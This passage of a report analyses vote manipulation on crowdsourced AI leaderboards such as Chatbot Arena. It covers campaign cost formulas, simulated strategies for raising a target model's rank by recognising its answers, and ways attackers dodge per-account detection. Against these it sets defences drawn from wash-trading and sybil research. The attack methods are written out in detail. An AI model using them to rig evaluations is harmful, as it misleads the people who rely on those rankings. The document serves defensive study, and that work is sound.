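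Drop and flip counts apply more directly to people inside the platform. An employee who could edit the records would need only three flips to change the leader in the Arena data. Filters against suspicious votes also delete data, and if two deletions can change first place, a small adjustment to a filter could change it too. An operator can check this by running the audit on votes that are borderline under its filters.

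Removing a whole model can have a larger effect. Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model in the Arena dataset along with all its battles, 6.2% of the total. Of the remaining models, 28 changed rank, one of them by ten places. A platform that retires a model and discards its votes could cause this much movement without any manipulation.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues used influence scores to promote and demote models, recalculating after each vote which rival the target model had to overtake or fall behind. Computing the scores requires knowing how often each pair of models has been compared, so detailed public records help attackers as well as auditors.

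Percentages can make large boards look more fragile than they are. By the square-root rule, erasing a lead of two standard errors takes about 90 votes in a pool of 2,000 and 450 in a pool of 50,000. The lead in the larger pool takes five times as many votes to erase, but it looks more fragile because those votes are 0.9% of the pool rather than 4.5%. Dividing by all the votes in a dataset makes the percentage even smaller, because most of those votes concern other models. An audit report should give the number of votes as well as the percentage, and how many votes each of the two models has.

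Oyarhoseini and colleagues also combine three results into an overall robustness score that is hard to use. It averages how many changes it takes to replace the leader, how much uncertainty remains after a fixed number of changes, and how well the overall order survives. Chatbot Arena scores 0.656 and MT-bench 0.662, although replacing the leader took three flips in Chatbot Arena and 46 in MT-bench. The other two components are close to 1 for both datasets, so the average barely reflects this difference. The first component also does not match the published counts. For MT-bench, 46 flips out of a maximum of 168 should give 0.27, but the paper reports 0.048.

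The test of the overall order is more informative on its own. It uses Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of models the same way and −1 when they disagree on every pair. In the Arena data, three flips could change the leader, but thirty well-chosen flips lowered τ only to about 0.985, which means that about 15 of the 2,016 pairs (less than 1%) changed order.

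## Limiting and checking each account

One person can easily cast a few thousand votes if a platform accepts them all from a single browser. Platforms therefore try to make each account and each prompt require more effort or money, and they check voters' records for signs of dishonesty. These defences are much weaker against a group whose members each cast a few votes, and the group's combined votes may be enough to change a model's rank when there are few votes overall.

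### The price of a campaign

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, add up the cost of a campaign as

cost = ⌈*N* / *m*⌉ × price per account + *N* × price per action + cost of the detector

Here *N* is the number of actions (votes or prompts), and *m* is the number the platform allows each account. The brackets mean rounding up, since nobody can buy part of an account.

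In the researchers' simulation, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 206,000 interactions. On a platform with no defences, a single account could submit all of them for almost nothing, so the only real expense would be the detector that recognises the target's answers, which they estimated at $440 at most. For each prompt, they collected 50 answers from every model, at up to 512 tokens (word fragments) per answer. That cost at most 12.8 cents for a commercial model and 4.6 cents for an open one, or about $2.20 for ten commercial and twenty open models. Doing this for 200 prompts brings the total to $440. The estimate assumes a platform with no defences, so it doesn't apply to Arena, which already had bot detection and filtered its prompts.

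If the platform rejected any prompt that someone had already used, a voter with this kind of detector would have to train a new one for every prompt. At $2.20 each, 206,000 prompts would cost about $453,000, which in theory makes the campaign a thousand times more expensive.

The $453,000 figure does not apply when a voter can recognise the target without training on each prompt. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model with a watermark that the voter can detect. A developer can search its own logs and needs no detector. Other voters can use a detector that works on unfamiliar prompts, such as the classifier from *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. All of these voters can use a new prompt with no work beyond writing it.

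The figure also depends on which prompts the rule covers. The campaign took 206,000 prompts but only 3,127 votes. If the platform checks for repeats only among prompts that led to a vote, a voter can keep submitting one prompt until the target appears. The campaign then needs 3,127 different prompts, which cost about $6,900.

Even the strict version adds little protection on a small board. Closing a 10-point gap for the third-placed model on the web development board would take about 850 battles, which would cost $1,870 at the same price per prompt.

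### What each measure adds

The next table applies the formula to both campaigns. Only the $440 and the $2.20 come from the study. The other prices are assumptions: $2 per thousand solved CAPTCHAs (tests meant to tell people from programs), 10 cents per account with a confirmed email address, and $1 per account with a confirmed phone number. The table also assumes that a detector for web pages costs the same as one for text.

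| Defence | 206,000 interactions | 850 battles |
|---|---|---|
| None | $440 | $440 |
| CAPTCHA on every prompt | $852 | $442 |
| Email login, 50 prompts per account | $852 | $442 |
| Phone check, 50 prompts per account | $4,560 | $457 |
| Phone check, 10 prompts per account | $21,040 | $525 |
| No repeated prompts | $453,200 | $1,870 |

The smaller, 850-battle campaign stays cheap because the formula multiplies every price by a small number. With ten prompts per account, each account would have to cost about $42 to bring the campaign's total to $4,000.

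A CAPTCHA adds only a small charge per action, because commercial services solve them at a fixed price. It adds more to the cost if it forces the organiser to hire people instead of running a script. At 30 seconds per battle and an assumed wage of $5 an hour, the larger campaign would cost about $8,600 in wages and the smaller one $35. Arena adopted Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores each visitor's behaviour in the background instead of setting puzzles. Honest users may hardly notice it unless the site mistakes them for bots.

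Huang and colleagues consider requiring a login the most effective way to make accounts more expensive. Most honest users already have an email address or phone number, so logging in costs them no money. A site can also ask for a second proof of identity only when a login looks suspicious, so most people don't have to provide one. But some users may ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous, which would slightly change what the ranking measures.

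Some honest users will leave rather than log in. If a login requirement drives away 30% of honest votes, a campaign needs 30% fewer votes. The login must then raise the cost of each dishonest vote by at least 43% to keep the whole campaign from becoming cheaper. A phone check is harder to pass in bulk than an email check, but it probably drives away more honest users, because the average user casts only a few votes and many would not give a phone number to do that.

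A login also doesn't stop people who are willing to cheat with their own accounts. The operator of 3D Arena, a small ranking of models that generate 3D objects, added a login to prevent cheating and bots. dylanebert reported in *Preventing cheating* that some users still tried to skew the votes against certain models afterwards, and that the operator removed some users from the count.

Rate limits lower *m*, which forces a campaign to buy more accounts. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on the habits of honest users, for example by setting it at their median number of queries. That cap would restrict up to half of all honest users, including the most active, who supply a large share of the votes. Limits per internet address can restrict honest users too, because many people on a university or mobile network can share one address.

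A strict rule against repeated prompts would also reject honest votes, because people greet models in the same few words and try the same well-known riddles. The rule would count only the first vote on each such prompt.

### What Arena has in force

LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), dated 27 May, is the fullest public list of Arena's defences, but it is more than a year old. It names seven safeguards. Cloudflare, a web security company, screened all traffic for bots, and reCAPTCHA v3 ran on every chat and vote. LMArena capped the number of votes per internet address per day, looked for malicious users, filtered out low-quality data and thinned out very common prompts. LMArena also delayed new leaderboards so that staff could deal with problems by hand. It planned to add an optional login and further statistical checks.

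Two later versions of the policy do not mention CAPTCHAs, bot detection or a cap on votes: Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, and its newer *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Arena may still use all of these measures, but outsiders can no longer confirm this from the policy. Arena's changelog and help pages are the best evidence of what it does now.

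According to the Arena changelog for July 2025, the platform counts how often each prompt occurs and treats the most frequent 0.5% as over-represented. It keeps a limited number of votes on each of those prompts and discards the rest, which removes about 10% of all votes. This is far weaker than the ban behind the $453,000 figure, because a prompt can recur many times before it counts as frequent. The 3,127 votes in the simulated campaign, spread over 200 prompts, come to about 16 per prompt. Arena has not published its threshold, so it is unclear whether 16 would trigger the rule. The platform also identifies repeated prompts by comparing hashes, short codes computed from the text, which normally match only when two prompts are identical.

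In September 2025, Arena began removing the votes of users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. It described these users as voting arbitrarily, which suggests that it was targeting careless voters at least as much as dishonest ones. In January 2026, it applied its filters more consistently and began removing duplicates from the text-to-image and video boards as well. The rankings changed little overall, though Arena warned that scores could move more on boards with few votes.

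Votes on the video boards came through the chat service Discord, where people could vote on answers to other users' prompts. This let a group of people all vote on the same battle. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote on the result, so every vote takes a new prompt.

Account rules differ between boards. In its sign-up instructions of 14 April, Arena (2026) requires a login for its image and video arenas. Visitors can explore the site without one, so text battles seem to remain open to anyone. People can sign up through Google or with an email address, though not a temporary one. Arena doesn't mention a phone check.

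In March, Arena (2026) confirmed that it limits how often people can use each model and how often they can chat overall, but gave no figures. In August, Arena (2026) was testing daily credits that exempt text and code battles. The Arena FAQ also invites people to cast as many votes as they like. Arena depends on volunteers, so it has good reason to encourage voting, but the invitation also leaves *m* high for dishonest voters.

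| Measure | Latest public confirmation | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Login | April 2026 | Required for image and video, apparently not for text battles |
| Limits on chats | March 2026 | No figures; credit trial exempts text and code battles |
| Author-only voting on video | March 2026 | One voter per battle |
| Limits on repeated prompts | January 2026 | Affected the top 0.5% of prompts in July 2025 |
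| Filter for anomalous voters | September 2025 | Threshold unpublished |
| Daily vote cap per internet address | May 2025 | Missing from later policies |
| Cloudflare and reCAPTCHA | May 2025 | Missing from later policies |

### Accounts and people

Research on fake identities explains why none of these measures can guarantee one vote per person. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which gave the problem its name, studied computer networks whose members know one another only through messages. Such a network can try to expose fake members by giving every member a task that uses up some resource, such as computing time, but someone with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can still pass as ten members. If the network doesn't test everyone at the same moment, that person can reuse the same resources for any number of identities, one after another.

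A CAPTCHA has this second weakness because a person who solves one for one account can solve another for a second account a minute later. Douceur concluded that, under realistic conditions, only a trusted authority that certifies identities can keep fake ones out. A leaderboard with a Google login relies on Google as that authority, but Google confirms only that an account exists, and the same person may own several.

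If a platform cannot prevent extra accounts, it might try to count votes in a way that makes those accounts useless. A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by casting additional votes under other names. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2008) shows that all false-name-proof rules that treat all alternatives alike and never leave anyone worse off for voting take the same form. With some fixed probability, the rule picks a winner at random from all the alternatives. Otherwise, it draws two alternatives at random and picks the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin between them if voters disagree.

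Under such a rule, if even one of 10,000 voters dissents, a coin toss decides the result. The rule is safe because it uses almost none of the information in the votes. Conitzer's theorem concerns the choice of one winner and doesn't strictly cover Bradley–Terry scores, but the same conflict applies to leaderboards, because a ranking that responds to the number of people who prefer a model also responds to the number of accounts that vote for it.

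The result changes if each extra vote has a cost, a case that *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) studies for choices between two alternatives. As the number of voters grows, the best rule that gives nobody a reason to buy extra votes becomes almost certain to pick the majority's favourite. This supports making accounts and actions more costly. However, if a group such as a company, fan club or betting syndicate can share the cost of extra votes, the best rule that gives it no reason to buy them picks the majority's favourite much less reliably, even with many voters.

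### Testing one voter's record

A platform can also look at how each account has voted. Huang and colleagues start from the assumption that honest voters broadly agree about which models are better. The leaderboard's past votes give the chance *p* that an honest voter would have made each choice in an account's record. For a record of *n* votes, the test statistic is

T = −2 ln(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)

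Surprising votes make T larger. The operator simulates many honest voting records of the same length as the account's and flags the account if fewer than 1% of them have a T at least as large. For example, suppose an account has voted three times, each time for a model with a 10% chance of winning. An honest voter would have a 0.1% chance of producing that record, so the operator flags the account.

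On Arena's public data, the test detected a crude strategy that always voted for the target and voted at random in all other battles, because random votes often favour a clearly weaker model. When the simulated attacker followed the public ranking in the other battles, it easily avoided detection.

Min and colleagues tried the same test on their own strategies. It detected target-only voters who otherwise chose at random, as well as the version of omnipresent voting that uses the full vote history. When the attacker made about 20% of the votes ordinary, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the gain in rank shrank by less than 15%. The version that uses only public scores was hard to detect even without added ordinary votes.

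The likelihood test also can't distinguish a loyal supporter from anyone else when two models are evenly matched, because either choice then has a probability of one half. Twenty votes for the same model therefore give the same T as ten votes for each. Counting how often an account picks each model works better in this case.

### Publishing slightly wrong scores

Huang and colleagues propose a way to detect voters who disguise themselves by copying the public ranking. The platform keeps the true scores secret and publishes a version with small random errors. Honest voters judge the answers themselves, so their votes follow the true scores on average, while a voter who imitates the leaderboard also follows its errors. For each account, the platform divides the probability of its votes under the published scores by their probability under the true scores, and a high ratio suggests an imitator.

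In the simulations, more noise made detection easier but also moved models further from their true ranks. As a rough calculation, suppose the platform adds errors with a standard deviation of 10 points to every score. A model with a true 10-point lead over another would then appear below it 24% of the time. The typical error in the gap between two models would be 14 points, which changes the expected result of an even battle by only about two percentage points. The platform would therefore need about 5,600 votes from an account to reach odds of 100 to 1 that the account is an imitator.

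With errors of 100 points, about 70 votes would be enough, but a true 10-point lead would appear reversed 47% of the time, so readers would learn almost nothing about the order of neighbouring models. Both calculations assume that the imitator reproduces the published win rates in fairly even battles. If dishonest voters abstain when the target is absent, they leave no imitated votes to test.

Adding noise to published scores also conflicts with releasing the votes behind them. In May 2025 LMArena promised to release every vote behind its public leaderboard so that others could reproduce it, but anyone with those votes could also recompute the true scores. Under its later policies, it promises to release only a portion of the data, which makes the true scores harder to recompute but also limits independent audits. Noise would also determine the outcome of some bets on close races. Arena's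 policies don't mention publishing altered scores.

### Streaks and upsets

Min and colleagues tested two simpler rules. Under the first, the platform discards an account's next 200 votes if the account makes the same choice in a set number of battles in a row. A target-only voter who abstains whenever the target is absent can trigger this rule by abstaining in battle after battle. Even with the limit set at 100 battles, the rule removed 80% of the gain in rank from this strategy.

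The rule worked because the simulated board was large. With 129 models and even pairing, the target has about a 21% chance of being absent from 100 battles in a row, so streaks of that length are common. With 34 models, the chance is 0.2%, and the rule would rarely apply. Restoring the 21% chance would mean lowering the limit to about 26 battles. That lower limit would also catch honest people who come for the free answers and rarely vote. Min and colleagues add that a voter can avoid the rule by choosing at random when the target is absent, although the likelihood test can catch that.

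The second rule filters individual votes, so it still works when one person uses many accounts. It discards a vote if the losing model's chance of winning, estimated from past votes, was above a threshold. The table shows how many places the target gained at three thresholds.

| Strategy | 90% threshold | 80% threshold | 70% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnipresent, full vote history | 10 | 8 | 6 |
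| Omnipresent, public scores only | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Target-only with abstention | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Even at its strictest, the filter left the omnipresent strategies with gains of six to seven places. A 70% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 147 points, so the filter lets through every vote between models closer than that, including all votes between the leading models on a typical board.

The filter also distorts honest results, and Min and colleagues don't report how many honest votes it removes. Suppose a model's true win rate against a weaker one is 75%, a lead of 191 points, and the pair already has 1,000 votes. Another 1,000 honest votes arrive, with 750 wins and 250 losses. At the 70% threshold, the filter keeps all the new wins and discards all the new losses, which raises the recorded win rate to 86% and the lead to 311 points.

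This problem affects new models most. If a model's first votes put it too low, the filter discards its later honest wins over stronger models as suspicious, so the error persists. If dishonest early votes put it too high, the filter preserves the false score in the same way. A platform with small pools would do better to flag such votes for review than to delete them automatically.

### How much a short record can hide

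Counting an account's votes for one model can catch manipulation that the likelihood test misses in close races, but it requires many votes from that account. Suppose an account votes for the target model in all five of its matchups against equally strong opponents. An honest voter would do that about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so a test with a 1% threshold would not flag the account. The next table shows how many votes in a row for one model would be suspicious.

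| Target's honest win rate | Votes in a row to fail a 1% test | Votes in a row to fail a 1-in-100,000 test |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 | 10 |
| 50% | 7 | 17 |
| 60% | 10 | 23 |
| 70% | 13 | 33 |

Supporters of a weak model are detected sooner than supporters of a strong one, who can cast a dozen votes without failing the looser test because honest voters often prefer that model too.

The looser test also flags many honest voters. Among 100,000 honest voters with records long enough to test, a 1% threshold flags about 1,000. If there are also 50 dishonest accounts and the test catches every one, fewer than 5% of the flagged accounts are dishonest. Discarding all votes from flagged accounts would mostly exclude people with unusual tastes, perhaps including specialists who notice errors that others miss. It could also change which model ranks first, as dropping random votes sometimes did in Jenny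 Huang and colleagues' audit.

A threshold of 1 in 100,000 would flag only about one of those honest voters, but an account could then cast 16 straight votes for an evenly matched target without being flagged. An operator might reasonably use this threshold to delete votes and the looser one to choose accounts for closer inspection.

Rate limits make this problem worse. Ten accounts could carry out the 850-battle campaign on the web development board with 85 battles and five dishonest votes each. If the platform allows only 20 battles per account, the campaign needs 43 accounts and costs more. But each account then meets the target only once or twice, and no test of a single account's record can detect one or two dishonest votes.

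Huang and colleagues accept this limit, writing that it is nearly impossible to stop a well-resourced attacker, who could hire many people to vote. They judge a defence by how many dishonest votes one account can cast before the platform catches it. If 50 votes are enough to matter on a leaderboard, a limit of five per account means a campaign needs only ten people. Each person's record would pass the 1% test, even if all 50 votes went to the same model. Ten honest voters facing the same evenly matched battles would produce that combined result less than once in a quadrillion tries.

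## Finding coordinated accounts with methods from wash-trading research

An operator must work out which accounts belong together before combining their records. Researchers who look for wash trading face the same problem, because each account in a ring of sham traders may look normal by itself.

### Trades that cancel out

The plainest sign of wash trading is a closed loop. If A sells 100 tokens to B, B sells them to C and C sells them back to A, the market records 300 tokens of trading although nobody's holdings have changed. Victor and Weintraud (2021), in *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, searched for loops in 8.9 million trades on IDEX and EtherDelta, two exchanges that record every trade and account on a public ledger. They began with groups of accounts that loops had connected at least 100 times. Within each group, they looked for sets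 of trades over an hour, a day or a week that left every account's holdings almost unchanged.

Victor and Weintraud found $159 million of wash trades, which made up 4% of all trades on IDEX and 1.3% on EtherDelta. They treat the total as a minimum because they set strict limits. Looser limits would catch more wash trades, but also honest short-term traders who happened to buy their tokens back from the same person. This is more likely in a small market, where the same few people trade with each other repeatedly.

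Many exchanges don't reveal which accounts traded, so outsiders have to look for oddities in the trades themselves. Cong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Crypto Wash Trading*, tested 448 million trades on 29 exchanges, using three exchanges licensed by New York State as an honest baseline. One test used Benford's law, which gives the chance that a number in many kinds of natural data starts with the digit *N*:

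P(*N*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*N*)

One test used Benford's law, under which about 30% of trade sizes should start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. All three licensed exchanges followed the law, while half of the 16 least-visited unlicensed ones broke it for at least one cryptocurrency. A second test checked for round trade sizes, which people prefer and trading programs often don't use. A third checked whether trades became rarer as their size increased at the rate usual in financial markets.

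To estimate the amount of fake trading, Cong and colleagues took the ratio of unrounded to round trades on the licensed exchanges and counted any excess of unrounded trades elsewhere as fake. By this estimate, fake trades averaged 77.5% of volume on the unlicensed exchanges. The method doesn't identify which trades are fake, and its estimate depends heavily on the baseline. If an exchange attracted many honest automated traders, some of their trades would be counted as fake.

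Researchers can rarely check such estimates, but hackers once leaked a large Bitcoin exchange's internal records, which showed people trading with themselves. Aloosh and Li (2023), in *Direct Evidence of Bitcoin Wash Trading*, used those trades as known cases to check detection tests. The tests of first digits and round sizes were useful, but the test of large trades led to the wrong conclusion. Digit and size tests need a lot of fake trading to work. Victor and Weintraud saw normal-looking trade sizes on both exchanges they studied, probably because wash trades were a small share of the total.

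### Scoring accounts by their trading partners

Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, developed a method that doesn't require a complete loop. They reasoned that wash traders repeatedly sell what they have just bought, and trade mostly with others who do the same. They applied the method to 67.7 million trades by 1.33 million wallets (accounts) on Polymarket from November 2022 to October 2025.

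Each wallet starts with a score between 0 and 1, the share of its trading in markets where it sold off at least 99.5% of a holding. The method then updates every score repeatedly:

new score = ½ × starting score + ½ × average score of trading partners

Each partner's score is weighted by the volume traded with them. An honest day trader might start at 1 but settle at 0.7 if their partners' scores settle at an average of 0.4. A wallet that trades only with wallets scoring 1 stays at 1. After 12 rounds the scores had stopped changing, and the researchers flagged trades in which both wallets scored above a threshold. For each market, they chose the threshold that best separated a group trading mostly with itself from everyone else.

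The method flagged 24% of all shares traded and 14% of wallets. Flagged trading peaked at nearly 60% of weekly volume in December 2024 and fell below 5% the following summer. Using a fixed threshold of 0.9 for every market flagged 29% of shares traded, while using 0.99 flagged 18%, so the finding of extensive wash trading is more certain than any exact percentage. When the paper's first version appeared in November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Polymarket was reviewing it and that the researchers did not suggest the exchange was responsible.

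When Sirolly and colleagues tried Victor and Weintraud's loop method on the same data, it missed a large part of the suspicious volume because many of the trades never formed a loop. Their own method, at its preferred settings, did not flag a wallet that passed the same shares back and forth with 1,811 others, all created within 18 minutes. It also flagged nothing in the three largest markets, all about the 2024 US presidential election, although the research firm Chaos Labs had judged about a third of the presidential market's volume to be wash trading.

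A researcher's choice of test can determine most of what they find. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) applied three tests to trading in meme coins, which are cryptocurrencies based on jokes and internet trends. Of the 1,014 suspicious events identified, 81% were detected by only one test. *Beyond the Surface* (2023) combined trading records for digital collectibles with evidence of links between accounts, and found many cases that the trading records alone had not revealed.

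### Fake reviews of AI agents

The closest case to voting on AI models is ERC-8004, a public registry for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for users, sometimes for payment). Since early 2026, anyone with a cryptocurrency wallet has been able to rate an agent there. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can send money to a new wallet and use that wallet to post a review.

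In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) traced where each reviewer's wallet got its first money. They flagged wallets that shared a source as possible sybils, then recalculated every agent's score without reviews from those wallets.

| Blockchain | Reviewers | Reviews | Reviewers flagged | Reviews removed | Rated agents left with no score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
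| Ethereum | 618 | 3,058 | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 29,444 | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 3,073 | 122,798 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

On BNB Smart Chain, about 45 wallets wrote nearly all the reviews. Removing their reviews left more than three-quarters of the rated agents with no score. Among agents that still had reviews, the median score fell by 11 points out of 100 on Ethereum but rose by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The flagged reviews did not all inflate scores, and some may have come from automated monitoring rather than attempts to promote an agent.

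Shared funding is also weak evidence by itself, because a cryptocurrency exchange may send thousands of unrelated customers their first money from the same wallet. Xiong and colleagues excluded funding that came through smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but this rule would not exclude exchanges' ordinary wallets. They call the groups candidates and look for further evidence in how each group behaved.

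One group of 80 wallets on Base is hard to explain innocently. A single operator funded them all, and each gave ten agents a score of 100. Of these wallets, 56 had made exactly eight transactions before their first review, and all but one made no further transactions after their reviews. The operator funded the wallets through a smart contract, so the study's headline percentages probably leave out this group, even though it is the most convincing case of coordination in the study.

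### What carries over to votes

Trading loops have no equivalent on a leaderboard because a vote has no counterparty. The scoring method of Sirolly and colleagues could still carry over if the operator linked accounts by shared devices, similar prompts or close sign-up times. Each account could start with a score from the single-account tests, which the method would then update using the scores of linked accounts. Sign-up times can be revealing, as with the 1,811 Polymarket wallets created within 18 minutes.

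Unlike a market, a leaderboard platform draws the pairs itself, so it also knows how often an account should have seen any model. Voters control only what they ask, whether and when they vote, and which answer they choose. A coordinated group can leave a pattern in each of these.

**Skipping.** Suppose an account on the web development board sees 85 battles, votes in the five that include the target model and skips the other 80. An honest user who voted in five battles at random would pick exactly those five about once in 33 million tries. A test for selective skipping would therefore flag the account, even though its five votes look normal. If the group instead uses more accounts, each seeing 20 battles and voting only in the one with the target, an honest user would match each account's record one time in 20. That is too common to flag any single account, but the test would still catch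 forty such accounts if their records were combined.

The test requires the platform to keep records of battles without a vote. The test should also compare each account with others shown the same model, because people may vote more readily when one answer is clearly better. Dishonest voters can avoid detection by voting honestly whenever the target is absent, but this takes more of their time.

**Similar prompts.** A group using one detector may keep returning to the prompts on which it works best. Instead of matching only identical text, the platform can convert prompts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and look for near matches, as Xiong and colleagues did to merge copied agent descriptions. They also measured how repetitive each group's reviews were, using the effective number of different values:

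D = 2^H, where H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of reviews with each value. If the same measure is applied to prompts, 90 votes spread evenly over three prompts give D = 3, while 90 votes on 90 different prompts give D = 90. One Ethereum group of nine reviewers had an effective number of 1.7 for its scores, because 89% of its ratings were 100.

Bettors' votes have to arrive before the market settles, so the operator can compare the target's win rate just before that time with its earlier rate. Suppose a model that normally wins half its battles gets 600 honest votes in the last day, plus 45 dishonest votes for it. Its win rate rises to 53.5%, and a rise that large would happen by chance about 4% of the time. If the 45 votes all arrive in the last hour alongside 25 honest ones, the model wins about 57 of 70 battles, which would happen by chance less than once in a million tries.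 A group can hide by spreading its votes out, but it then has to start earlier.

News about a model can also bring many honest visitors at once. This raises the number of votes but shouldn't change the model's win rate much, because the visitors don't know which answer is the model's.

### Eighteen accounts with five votes each

Suppose 18 accounts each vote in five battles between a target model and an equally strong opponent, and choose the target every time. Each account passes a single-account test with a 1% threshold, but together they have chosen the target in all 90 battles, which honest voters would do about once in 10²⁷ tries.

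In practice the opponents differ in strength, so the operator needs the honest chance *p* that the target wins each battle. With W as the group's total votes for the target, a pooled test uses

z = (W − Σ*p*) / √(Σ*p*(1 − *p*))

The top of the fraction is the number of extra wins, and the bottom is how much chance alone would typically move the total. In this example, z is 45 / 4.74, or about 9.5, and values above 3 are rare by chance.

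A more careful group might vote for the target in only 72 of 90 battles (80%). The next table shows how often honest voters would produce each result, depending on the target's honest win rate.

| Target's honest win rate | One account, 5 of 5 | 18 accounts, 90 of 90 | 18 accounts, at least 72 of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 1 in 10²⁷ | 1 in 250 million |
| 60% | 8% | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 23,000 |
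| 70% | 17% | 1 in 10¹⁴ | 1 in 45 |

The last column shows how much the careful group's result depends on the baseline. If the operator believes that the target wins half its battles but it really wins 70%, a result that honest voters produce once in 45 tries looks like a one-in-250-million event. This mistake is easiest to make with a new model, whose win rate is based on few votes. The operator should calculate the baseline without the suspected accounts and allow for its uncertainty.

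The test also works only if the operator chose the 18 accounts for a reason unrelated to their votes for the target, such as a shared device. Suppose 576 honest voters each see the target five times against equally strong opponents. On average, 18 will choose it every time by chance. An operator who picks out those 18 and pools their votes will get the same one-in-10²⁷ result.

The number of perfect records can still be informative. Among 1,000 honest voters, about 31 should have one. With the 18 dishonest accounts added, the operator would see about 49, and chance alone would produce that many less than 1% of the time. Like the estimate by Cong and colleagues, this excess suggests that something is wrong but doesn't show which accounts are responsible. Deleting all 49 would remove about 31 honest voters along with the 18 dishonest accounts.

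### Correcting for the number of groups searched

An operator who doesn't know where to look may test thousands of groups. If 10,000 honest groups each have a 1% chance of failing, about 100 will fail. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 10,000 groups, a group then fails only if its result would have a probability below one in a million if the group were honest. Both versions of the 18-account group would still fail if the target's honest win rate was 50%, but at 60% the careful version would pass.

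The correction becomes useless if the operator searches every possible group. There are more than 10³⁸ ways to choose 18 accounts from 1,000, so the threshold would have to fall below one in 10⁴⁰, and even 90 votes out of 90 would not be flagged. It's much better to sort accounts into a limited number of groups by device, prompts or sign-up time before looking at which models they voted for. An operator who finds a group through its votes can test it on the votes it casts the following month.

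Groups often overlap, because one account may share a device with some accounts and prompts with others. To account for this, the operator can run a simulation that keeps every account's votes but shuffles the accounts among the groups, then repeat the whole search and record the most extreme result. After 1,000 shuffles, a real group is suspicious if its result is more extreme than 99% of the recorded results. The operator should shuffle accounts only within the same language and subject, since people who ask about the same things may have similar tastes.

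A less strict rule is enough if staff will review the accounts before removing any votes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can limit the average share of false alarms among flagged groups to 5%. The operator sorts the *m* groups tested from least to most probable, finds the last position *k* where the probability is no more than 5% × *k* / *m*, and sends every group up to that position to review. For example, with 10,000 groups, 20 would qualify if the twentieth had a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less, and about one of those 20 would be a false alarm.

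### Testing without confirmed cases

There is no public set of confirmed dishonest Arena votes on which to test these methods. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* tested only single accounts run by simulated attackers, and none of the wash-trading studies used arena votes. Arena has publicly described its filter for anomalous voters, but in those descriptions it doesn't explain whether the filter also tests groups. The methods are promising for leaderboards, but the evidence that they work comes from markets and reviews.

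Sirolly and colleagues had no confirmed cases either, so they checked their results against information the scoring had not used. Among wallets that had sold off a holding at least once, 44% of those with high scores typically did so within a minute, compared with 6% of those with low scores. Many suspicious wallets had also sent money directly to one another or had similar names. These checks support the method, but the researchers had chosen some settings by how well they picked out visibly strange groups, so those groups aren't independent evidence that the settings work.

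An operator could similarly form groups from prompts and sign-up times, then check whether the flagged accounts share devices more often than other accounts do. The simulated campaigns that measure how many votes get past the filters can also show how many groups the tests catch. Paid testers would make these campaigns more realistic because they would behave in ways the operator hadn't planned, but the platform would need to keep their votes out of the public scores. Both approaches still miss strategies that neither the operator nor the testers think of. The operator can measure false alarms by running the tests on arbitrary groups, such as accounts whose ID numbers end in the same digits.

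### Fan communities and privacy

An honest fan community can trigger several of these tests at once. Its members may hear about a launch on the same forum, arrive within an hour and try the same riddle. If they vote without knowing which model wrote each answer, their favorite model's win rate should stay close to normal. The operator can therefore investigate a group because of shared timing and prompts, but wait for an unusual voting record before removing anything.

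Shared taste makes coordination harder to identify. Suppose the 18 accounts belong to Persian speakers, and the target wins 70% of battles on Persian prompts but only 50% overall. Their 72 votes for the target in 90 battles would then be fairly ordinary, but a test using the overall rate would flag them. Comparing the group with other Persian speakers avoids this error if there are enough of them. On a board with few votes, the group may account for most of the votes on Persian prompts, leaving the operator with no independent baseline.

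Linking accounts also means collecting information that many voters wouldn't expect a leaderboard to use. Prompts can contain medical questions or company secrets, and device and network records can reveal where someone lives or works. These records can also link people wrongly, for example when a family shares a computer. Operators can reduce the risk by starting with tests of skipping and timing, which don't require linking people. If they need device records, they can store them as coded identifiers and delete them after a fixed period.

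These precautions make outside checks harder. Anyone can repeat the Polymarket and ERC-8004 studies because the blockchains are public, but a leaderboard can't safely publish its voters' device records and prompts. It could let an independent auditor run the tests on the leaderboard's servers and publish only the results. Hackers could still leak the stored records, as they did with the Bitcoin records that Aloosh and Li used.

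## Counting and publishing votes when data are few

Some dishonest votes will pass every test, so an operator also has to decide how much evidence to require before publishing a score and how much one account may affect it. These choices matter most on small leaderboards, where a rule that discards many honest votes gives the remaining dishonest ones more influence.

### Minimum votes and ties

A minimum number of votes keeps a model off the leaderboard until its score has settled. In May 2025, LMArena listed a public model after 3,000 votes, or sooner if its confidence interval was narrow enough to separate it from its neighbours. By April 2026, Arena (2026) required at least 1,000 votes, though it said models typically collect more. The 95% interval is about ±22 points at 1,000 votes, compared with ±12 at 3,000. Raising a model's score by 10 points takes about 30 dishonest votes at 1,000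 votes, compared with 89 at 3,000.

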